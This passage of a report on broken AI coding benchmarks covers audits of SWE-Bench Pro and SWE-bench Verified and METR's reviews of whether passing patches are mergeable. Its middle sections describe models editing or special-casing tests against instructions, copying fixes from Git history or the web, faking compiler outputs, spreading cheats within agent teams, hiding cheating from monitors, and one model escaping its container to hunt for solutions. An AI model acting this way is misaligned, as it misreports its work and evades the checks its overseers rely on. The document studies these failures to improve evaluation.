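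In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the public benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% from February, this estimate is a share of the whole public benchmark, because the filter covered every task. Any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise the estimate.

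OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. The first two are overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, which OpenAI called narrow and wide tests in its February audit. The third is misleading prompts, which point the model toward behavior that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two. The fourth is low-coverage tests, which let incomplete patches pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents named it in 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

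OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. It stood to gain from the benchmark's decline. According to The Decoder, its GPT-5.5 model had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. In June the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, and GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Opus 4.8. But others have found similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% of the public tasks for over-strict tests alone, although nobody has measured how often the judges are wrong on this benchmark.

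OpenAI now wants experienced developers to build benchmarks specifically for testing models. That may help, but it won't remove ambiguity. DeepSWE's creators wrote its 113 prompts from scratch, and *TestJack* (2026) still found 29 of them underspecified. This doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSWE's tests reject correct code, because *TestJack* counted requirements that models had skipped while still passing the tests.

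### Could an honest model score 80%?

By the time of the July audit, the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken and reject every solution that the model neither remembered nor looked up, the model could pass at most the other 70%, or 512 tasks, by solving them itself. At least 75 of its passes would then have to come from memory, copying or luck. If it solved only 90% of the sound tasks, that number would rise to about 126.

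This limit is too low because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and a model can easily pass them without cheating. Excluding these low-coverage tasks lowers the broken share from 27.4% to 23.3% by the AI agents' count and from 34.1% to 24.7% by the engineers' count, which raises the limit to about 75 to 77%.

Over-strict tests don't reject every honest solution either, since an agent may follow the same convention as the original developer or choose the same obvious wording. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 entries passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. If honest models did equally well on the strictest 24% of SWE-Bench Pro, they could score up to 76 + 0.31 × 24, or about 83%. This limit could be too high, because the 31% may include remembered solutions. Still, a score of 80.3% doesn't prove that a model remembered anything, and individual cases like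 edit_only are much better evidence.

The rise in scores on the benchmark is easier to defend than the scores themselves. The best score rose 57 points in eight months, from 23.3%. Even if models went from failing all the broken tasks to passing them all, that would account for only 30 points, and the other 27 would have to come from sound tasks. Some of those gains could also come from memory, copying or a better setup. Scale Labs first reported 23.3% for GPT-5, but its leaderboard also lists the model at 41.8% with high reasoning effort.

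### The reply from SWE-Bench Pro's creators

Scale AI responded to OpenAI's audit in October 2026 by publishing *SWE-Bench Pro V2* with Reflection AI. The team reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, about two-thirds of the tasks in total. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* does not dispute OpenAI's findings.

More than half of these changes (247) concern problems in the grading software or the environment, such as a program that misread test results, so the two-thirds figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%. The faults most like OpenAI's four types are unstated requirements (141 tasks), instructions that contradict the tests (15) and insufficient tests (34). Together they affect 190 tasks, or 26%, which is close to what OpenAI's agents found.

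The team rewrote the instructions and left the tests almost unchanged. One task asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test checks for the name "Sample", but agents reported "Sample.app", as the instructions seemed to require. None of the systems the team had tried could solve this task. After an engineer added that the program should remove the ".app" ending, all five tested systems solved it. For each rewrite, a second engineer who had not seen the original task wrote a solution from the new instructions alone, and the team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed.

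Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested scores 87.2%. This strongly suggests that many earlier failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. The team warns against drawing conclusions from small differences among the top systems. It acknowledges that the public fixes are older than the models, and that blocking internet access during a test does not stop a model from using what it memorized in training.

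The repair makes the grading fairer but no closer to a maintainer's judgement. The new instructions give exact values and wording that a contributor to a real project would have to ask about or would learn in review. A score of 99.4% therefore means that a model can almost always build what a detailed specification describes, at least in projects it may have seen before.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

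OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but did not say which tasks it had judged broken, so nobody else can recalculate a score with those tasks excluded. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out this gap and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, anyone who publishes a score should also report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should report a separate score for that part.

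Scoring the unflagged tasks separately could make a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 entries solve 88% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu did not flag, against about 75% of all 500. Part of that difference exists because the flagged tasks are also harder, so the score without them is also biased. But a buyer who saw both scores would know that the choice of tasks changes the score by more than most of the gaps between leading models.

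Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark but did not disclose what the benchmark contains or who had checked it. AI companies already acknowledge some flaws in public benchmarks. OpenAI noted evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro on its launch page, and Anthropic said on its Claude Opus 4.7 page that its screens had flagged some problems as possibly memorized.

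The proposed public list of unstated details that tests require would help readers interpret a score, but it would also contain answers that later models might train on. OpenAI recommends password-protecting benchmark material and filtering it out of training data. An audit trail could use the same precautions, with the totals public and the details available only to people who check the benchmark.

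## Passing the tests without doing the task

GPT-5.2 passed the edit_only task because it had memorized Django's fix during training. Other models have passed coding tests by searching for the published fix during the task, or by tampering with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader or setup instead of doing the task.

A wrong patch can also pass when the agent has made an honest mistake, as IBM's did on the seaborn task. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) separates ordinary false positives, which need only a gap in the tests, from reward hacking, which also needs an agent that actively takes a shortcut. Intent can be hard to establish, so *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes an "unearned" pass from a "violation" and uses the second label only when there is evidence of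 deliberate exploitation.

The shortcuts depend on what the agent can access. If it can see the tests, it can write code that recognizes their inputs and returns the expected answers, which programmers call special-casing. If it can edit the tests or the grading program, it can change what counts as a pass. If the task comes from a public project, it can look for the original fix in the project's history or online.

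Code that special-cases the tests is useless to a project because it works only on those tests. A fix that the model copied or remembered may be mergeable, but it is little evidence of the model's skill. Copying is the main risk on SWE-bench, where the tests are hidden.

### ImpossibleBench

It is hard to tell from a pass alone whether a model cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. It changes the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 4 for a certain input, the changed test might require 5. The "one-off" version of each task replaces the correct test with the changed one, while the "conflicting" version includes both, so the tests also contradict each other.

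Claude Sonnet 4 changed the tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained programming problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the reference solution and an empty patch failed the changed tests, and kept 349 tasks.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The instructions told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task, and never to modify a test. Any pass therefore broke the instructions. These are the rates on the one-off SWE-bench tasks, with each company's older models first:

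| Model | Share of impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| o3 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 76% |

On the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%, so the large differences between these three models nearly disappeared. The type of task mattered even more, since GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Stronger models generally cheated more, but the two Claude 4 models cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

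On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, although the instructions forbade it. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one Django task, the tests required a single value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 made the value count as equal to any string.

These rates don't show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, which they can pass honestly. Some of the passes may also have come from confusion. One issue asks Django to use the new names of two database settings instead of the old ones, but the changed test requires the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and called this "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A developer who trusted the test might have made the same choice, but a developer given these instructions should at least have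 reported the contradiction.

### Instructions and access to the tests

Small changes in the instructions sometimes had a large effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions, which banned changes to the tests but didn't mention that a test might be wrong. With the strict instructions, it cheated 1% of the time. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

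Letting the agents end the run by flagging the task for a human worked better on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Part of the OpenAI models' cheating may therefore have come from a setup in which they were repeatedly prompted to try again after each failure.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks. It also blocked Claude Opus 4.1's usual way of cheating, but special-casing the tests still worked.

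### The fix in the repository's history

Most software projects use Git, a program that stores every past version of the code. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that some of its containers stored later versions of the project, including the fix. An agent that searched the whole history could find the fix and copy it.

SWE-bench's developers had tried to remove the later history, but their method missed some of it. They released corrected containers, but the old ones still have the leak. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the developers did further clean-up in early 2026. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports similar leaks in other benchmarks of the same type, including Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual.

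The developers said the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, but they based this on a quick search. In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a broader check of how closely submitted patches matched the golden patches. Apart from one entry with an upload error, submissions to SWE-bench Verified exactly matched the golden patch on an average of 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of 500, and none did so on more than 13%.

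Many of these matches are probably not the result of copying, since a one-line bug often has one obvious fix. The check would miss a fix that an agent copied and reworded, but it does rule out large-scale verbatim copying by the systems then on the leaderboard.

### Newer models look up more answers

Copying seems to have become much more common since then. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. Cursor had an AI agent read the transcripts of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

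Cursor then repeated the benchmark with the history removed and nearly all internet access blocked. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude's drop is much smaller than the audit might suggest. If 63% of its passes were copies, they made up about 55 points of its score, yet it lost only 14. It could apparently pass about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some answers.

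SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages, shows what copying can do to rankings and trends.

| Model and effort setting | Ordinary setup | Isolated setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |

Claude improved by 14.8 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in the ordinary setup but by only 6.0 in the isolated setup, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access to the history and the web. Composer dropped from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor tested.

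Cursor competes with some of these companies, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, so the results do little to promote it. A bigger problem is that blocking the web also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, which may explain some of the lost points. Jain notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that models tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

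*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Zheng and colleagues closed off the history, the web and leftover answer files on SWE-Bench Pro and found equally large differences between models. The score of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell from 78.8% to 57.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell only from 50.0% to 49.1%. GLM-5.2's lead shrank from 29 points to 8.

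Whether looking up a fix is cheating depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. A developer who found that someone had already fixed a bug would be right to use the fix. But new bugs have no existing fix to look up, and most readers of a benchmark score want to know how well the model would do on those.

### Attempts on longer tasks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking on 20 much larger tasks, such as writing a C compiler, with time limits of two to ten hours. They examined 1,300 runs with help from an AI judge that read what each agent had done. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step toward an exploit, such as probing the grader or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, the submitted work contained a deliberate attempt to get around the grader.

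GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. In one compiler run, GPT-5.5 gave up on some difficult language features and wrote code to produce the outputs needed to pass the visible tests.

None of the 132 submitted exploits earned a pass. Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers had AI agents attack the graders and fixed 12 weaknesses this revealed. The graders also check for cheating such as changed test files and hidden use of an existing program. But an exploit that fooled both the grader and the judge would be counted as a legitimate success, so Desai and colleagues treat their exploit rates as minimums.

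Exploit attempts also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as honest runs on the same task. This creates an incentive for any system under pressure to finish a long job to use them.

Claude Opus 4.8 submitted an exploit in only one of its 100 runs, but Cursor's audit found that it looked up answers in more than half of its runs on SWE-Bench Pro. A model that rarely tampers with a grader may still often copy answers, so no single cheating rate describes a model.

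### Cheating in teams of agents

In most benchmarks each agent works alone, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that can see one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench problems. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

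Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission automatically labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The "accepted" label seems to act partly as permission. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and weren't told this. But the record also shows agents a method that works, and they can still use it after it is rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped, but much less once the system had accepted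 a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

The 94% figure doesn't apply to every model. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task had a faulty test, the study can't show how often cheating would start in a real project. But it suggests that a model's behavior when working alone may not reliably predict its behavior in a team.

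### Why training on test results can encourage cheating

AI companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. For coding tasks, success usually means passing the tests. A fix that the model copied gets the same reward as one it worked out, so training can make copying more likely.

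The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, measured this in its own training runs. One of its models passed 60% of the time overall, 72% when it had retrieved material from the solution, and 41% when it had tampered with the grading program. Rewarding passes in this setup would probably encourage retrieval and discourage tampering. These are correlations, however, and the model may have tampered more on tasks where it was already failing.

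Other developers have seen similar behavior. According to Vaughan, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.2 learned during training to read protected files and probe hidden tests. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training took fixes from Git history and copied code from leftover versions of the project. The developers removed those sources and protected the test files.

The Qwen Team added a monitor that watches the model's behavior during training, along with a filter for badly specified tasks. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary score, which counts both, fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have thought the model had become worse.

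Punishing the model when a monitor catches it cheating can backfire. Vaid cites earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which models under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their written reasoning.

### What the safeguards catch

Hidden tests are the best protection against special-casing, since an agent can't write code for inputs it doesn't know. Because a project's tests may already be public, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) adds modified versions with values the agent has never seen. It also rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it without permission to read the expected answers or change the score. These measures don't catch an agent that finds and copies the real fix, because that fix passes any fair test.

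An isolated environment, with no later history and no internet, stops most copying, but it can't remove solutions that a model memorized in training. It is also easy to get wrong, because if the benchmark's developers delete too much of the history, projects that take their version number from it no longer build. Agents also sometimes escape the environment. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its container and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for a benchmark's solutions.

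*One to More, More to One* (2026) points out that reading transcripts can catch copying that the isolation missed, because transcripts record the agent's searches and downloads. They also show failed attempts, which scores leave out. But there are far too many transcripts for people to read, and AI readers make mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models transcripts of known cheats, the models caught 86 to 89% of those on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65% of those on SWE-bench tasks. For example, the models accepted Claude Opus 4.1's "backward compatibility" explanation.

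An AI model can also review the finished patch. Shetty and Jain (2025) did this for GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make software run faster. They had GPT-5 vote several times on each solution, and it judged about 30% of them to be reward hacks. The benchmark's correctness tests had caught many of these, but not all.

### How much of the gap hacking explains

Reward hacking probably explains very little of METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. METR took those patches from Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, with models up to GPT-5. The tests were hidden from the models, which makes special-casing difficult. Epoch AI now blocks internet access and deletes all repository history after the issue. However, its current setup dates from February 2026, and METR may have used runs with weaker protection.

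If some agents did copy the fix, that would make the gap look smaller. Suppose a tenth of the passing patches were copies of the golden patch. Maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches they reviewed, so they would accept about the same share of the copies. For the overall rate to be 50%, they must have accepted about 48% of the other patches, so removing the copies would lower the acceptance rate by two points. In an earlier review of 18 open-source tasks, METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution.

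Hacking could explain more of the gap between passing tests and being mergeable when agents can see or change the tests, as they usually can in a company's own code. A patch that special-cases the tests will pass them, but no careful reviewer would merge it. ImpossibleBench can't provide an estimate of how much of the gap hacking explains, because agents can pass its tasks only by cheating.

For benchmarks with hidden tests, the greater danger is that copying fixes inflates the merge rate as well as the test score. If a model copies the fix for 20 of 100 tasks, maintainers might accept 13 or 14 of those patches, which would count toward the model's merge rate in a study of mergeability.

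## METR's 2025 review of 18 open-source tasks

By the summer of 2025, the best models were passing 70 to 75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but a trial by METR suggested that AI tools were slowing experienced developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

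METR no longer thinks this result describes current tools. It began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say the estimates are unreliable and probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to work without AI and others held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, their median answers were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warns that such answers may be too high, since developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

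The first trial and the benchmarks also measured different things. Each task in the trial ended with a pull request, and the recorded time included any changes a reviewer asked for, while a benchmark run ends when the tests pass. METR suspected that this was part of the explanation, because AI might write working code that a developer then needs a long time to bring up to the project's standard. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an attempt to check this on 18 of the trial's tasks.

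### How METR reviewed the patches

Fifteen of the tasks came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library for scientific computing with about 8 million lines of code. The other three came from Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR chose tasks whose original pull request included tests, starting with the shortest.

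METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in a basic scaffold that let it search and edit files and run commands. The agent worked alone and submitted a pull request without seeing the tests. It had internet access, and METR excluded runs where it found the human solution online.

METR's staff then reviewed one randomly chosen run for each of 15 tasks and skipped the other three tasks for lack of time. They looked for five kinds of failure, from wrong core functionality to untidy formatting, and counted a pull request as mergeable only if it had none of them.

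### No patch was ready to merge

Of all the runs, 38% (±19 points) passed the hidden tests. Of the 15 reviewed runs, four (27%) passed. METR judged none of the 15 pull requests mergeable as it stood, and each had at least three of the five kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% (11) | 25% (1) |
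| Major parts of the change lack adequate tests | 91% (10) | 100% (4) |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% (8 of 9) | 75% (3) |
| Problems with formatting, style checks or type declarations | 73% (8) | 75% (3) |
| Other problems that would probably prevent a merge, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% (7) | 50% (2) |

Two of the tasks in the middle column needed no documentation, so METR left them out of that row.

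One of the four passing patches was a false positive because its core functionality was faulty. The other three worked, but none of the four included adequate tests, which test-based grading doesn't measure. Problems with documentation and formatting were about as common in the passing patches as in the failing ones, so METR could infer little about the rest of the work from a pass. But with only four passing patches, each patch shifts any percentage for that group by 25 points.

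Writing working code for these tasks doesn't seem to have been unusually hard. METR had earlier estimated that, in a set of automatically graded tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of those that take a person an hour. A pass rate of 38% on tasks that average 1.3 hours is roughly consistent with that estimate.

### The slice-grapheme-clusters task

One of the stdlib tasks shows how much of a pull request the tests can miss. The task was to add a function, sliceGraphemeClusters, that extracts part of a string by counting grapheme clusters, which are what a reader sees as single characters. An emoji of a family looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several joined together, and JavaScript's built-in function for extracting part of a string can cut through the middle of it. The issue specified the new function's three arguments (the string, the start and the end)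 and linked to a related function in the library.

The human developer had written 26 test cases. In one, slicing "hello" from 0 to 3 must return "hel". In another, slicing a string of three emoji (a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand) from 1 to 2 must return just the pizza. Other cases use Hindi and Chinese text, empty strings, end positions past the string's length, and negative positions, which count backwards from the end.

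The agent's function passed the tests. It makes a list of the boundaries between visible characters and cuts the string at two of them. The human's function steps through the string and copies the characters in the requested range. METR considered the two functionally identical, and thought the tests were thorough enough that passing them was strong evidence that the code was correct.

However, the agent's code is longer than it needs to be. The agent wrote its own code to count characters instead of using stdlib's existing *numGraphemeClusters* function. It checked the type of each argument, which METR called redundant. It also included a line to handle a count of zero, which can never occur because the code calculates the count by adding one to the number of boundaries. The extra code doesn't change the result for valid input, but the project's developers would have to read and maintain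 it.

METR's reviewers found every kind of failure except faulty core functionality. Much of the work of adding a function to stdlib is separate from writing the function itself. stdlib's *Overview for New Contributors* lists speed benchmarks, help text, type definitions, example code, a documentation page and tests that should ideally run every line. The hidden tests only call the function, so a contributor could leave out all of these and still pass.

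### Repair time

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each pull request mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. The original developers took an average of 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch, so fixing a pull request that passed took about a third of that time. By this measure the agent did a good deal of useful work, although none of its pull requests could be merged as submitted.

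The slice-grapheme-clusters patch had more kinds of failure than any of the other three passing patches, but it needed the least repair time, 15 minutes. Missing documentation and untidy formatting can be quick to fix, so the number of failures is a poor guide to how much work a patch needs before it can be merged.

Passing the tests isn't a reliable guide to how much work a patch needs before it can be merged. In one Hypothesis task, a user wanted the tool to generate example values for type aliases, which are new names that a programmer gives to existing Python types. The agent's patch ignored any rules that users had registered for generating an alias's values. It failed two tests, but METR thought it would take only 20 minutes to fix. A stdlib patch that passed its tests, for a function that applies an operation to each element of an array, needed 30 minutes of fixes, so a project might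 have preferred to receive the failing patch.

METR describes these estimates as very rough and subjective. Its reviewers could also compare the patches with the human solutions, which a developer reviewing a new patch cannot do. Taken literally, the estimates imply that even an average patch from this agent would save time, since 42 minutes is much less than 78. Yet the developers in METR's trial, who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, were slower with AI.

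They were directing the AI as they worked, so the comparison isn't exact, but repair time probably leaves out much of the work. Someone has to write the instructions, wait for the agent and understand its code before repairing anything. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, Burckhardt, a stdlib developer in the trial, describes an agent that kept trying to write a rule for checking code style without making progress. He had to keep watching it and couldn't do anything else.

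Newer tools still leave extra work after a first draft. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that adopting AI agents increased review times and the share of code changes that needed revision. The agents made coding more productive, but because of this bottleneck in review, only part of the gain carried through to the companies' software output.

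### What four passing patches can show

None of the four passing patches was mergeable, but four patches are too few to estimate the mergeable rate precisely. If a passing patch is mergeable with probability q, the probability that all four are unmergeable is (1 − q)⁴. This falls below 5% only when q is above about 53%, so the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from zero to about 53%. If the rate were about half, as in METR's larger 2026 study, all four patches would be rejected about one time in 16. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results is therefore weak evidence that models improved.

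The result for all 15 pull requests is more informative. By the same calculation, zero out of 15 rules out an overall merge rate above about 18% for this agent on similar tasks. But both calculations treat the patches as independent, and most came from one project with one set of rules, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The rules were also unusually strict. Hypothesis requires a maintainer's approval and usually a changelog entry. Its automatic checks also require 100% test coverage, meaning the tests must run every line of code. Many projects have much looser rules, and METR expects agents may do better in them. Since stdlib supplied 15 of the 18 tasks, the failure rates mainly describe how one agent performed in one demanding project.

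The reviewers worked for METR and were not maintainers of either project, which could have biased the result in either direction. They may have missed violations of unwritten rules, and METR says that it recorded only the most obvious problems. But a maintainer might have accepted some patches that the reviewers rejected, or fixed the formatting without complaint. METR also did not grade any human pull requests by the same criteria. Maintainers in its 2026 study rejected about a third of the golden patches, so even good human work might not have scored 100% here.

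Better instructions might have prevented some of the failures. METR prompted the agent to test its solution and run the project's style checks, but did not mention documentation or ask for permanent tests in the project's usual form. METR spent only a few hours on the prompt and thinks that project-specific instructions with good examples could help close the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge.

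Burckhardt's experience supports this. He used the same model in Cursor, with basic instructions about stdlib, and found it followed the project's conventions impressively well and reliably fixed style errors. In METR's review, 11 of the 15 patches had problems of that sort. His impressions may be too favorable, since he also believed AI had made him 20 to 30% faster during the trial. He still thought agents struggled with the last fifth of a task, including unwritten conventions and the reuse of existing code. Code reuse was one of the things the agent got wrong in the slice-grapheme-clusters task.

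Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and it may not have been typical even in 2025. A commenter on METR's LessWrong post called Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want, and asked METR to repeat the experiment with a newer one. Because METR tested only one model, its study can't show whether tests rank models correctly or track their progress.

METR saw the agent make partial progress on documentation, testing and code quality. It suggested that these skills might be improving as quickly as the ability to write working code, but from a lower starting point. If so, the merge rate could grow proportionally faster than the test score, because models would pass tests more often and a larger share of their passing patches would be mergeable.

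## METR's 2026 study with project maintainers

METR's first review covered only one model, and its reviewers were not maintainers. In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four maintainers reviewed patches from five models and decided whether they would merge them. It is the most direct measurement so far of how many passing patches on SWE-bench Verified a project would accept.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

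METR recruited the maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews high quality. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models passed the tests about as often on these issues as on the whole benchmark, so the sample wasn't unusually easy or hard.

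The patches came from Epoch AI's existing benchmark runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it was when the issue was open. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They also estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

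METR mixed in 47 golden patches, picked at random from those for the same issues. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but METR didn't tell them which. They could sometimes have guessed, because a golden patch is already part of their project's code and AI-written code has a recognizable style. In one of METR's example reviews, a maintainer complained about a "useless AI slop comment".

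Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers had no CI, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This helped the AI patches considerably, since inadequate tests were the one fault that all four passing patches shared in METR's 2025 review. The tasks were also much smaller, with golden patches that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 review.

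Each maintainer saw the same issue several times, with patches from different models, and could have become stricter or more lenient. METR checked and found no sign of this. The acceptance rate changed by 1.6 percentage points from one round of reviews to the next, with a standard error of 3.7.

METR's study included 265 AI patches that had passed the tests: 30 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some accounts get this wrong. AttractivePenguin, in *SWE-bench Scores Are Lying to You*, writes that all 296 AI patches had passed. The other 31 are almost certainly the failed patches that the maintainers reviewed as a separate check, since there were exactly 31 of those. METR's check for changing strictness lists 329 passing patches, 17 more than the combined total of 265 AI patches and 47 golden patches, and this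 difference remains unexplained.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written "golden" patches, or 32 of 47. Even a perfect model might have scored well below 100% with these reviewers, so METR divides every merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. An adjusted score of 100% would mean they accept the model's patches as often as the human ones. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because every golden patch passes the tests.

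Dividing by 0.68 gives the right score if the reviewers reject some good patches by chance but never accept a bad one. Suppose half of a model's patches are good. The maintainers accept 68% of those, or 34% of all the patches, and dividing by 0.68 gives the correct 50%. If they also accept a tenth of the bad patches, the acceptance rate rises to 39% and the adjusted score to 57%. The adjustment is also too large if some golden patches really fall short of the project's current standards. However, maintainers may have accepted some golden patches because they recognized them, in which case the adjustment is too small.

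### The size of the gap

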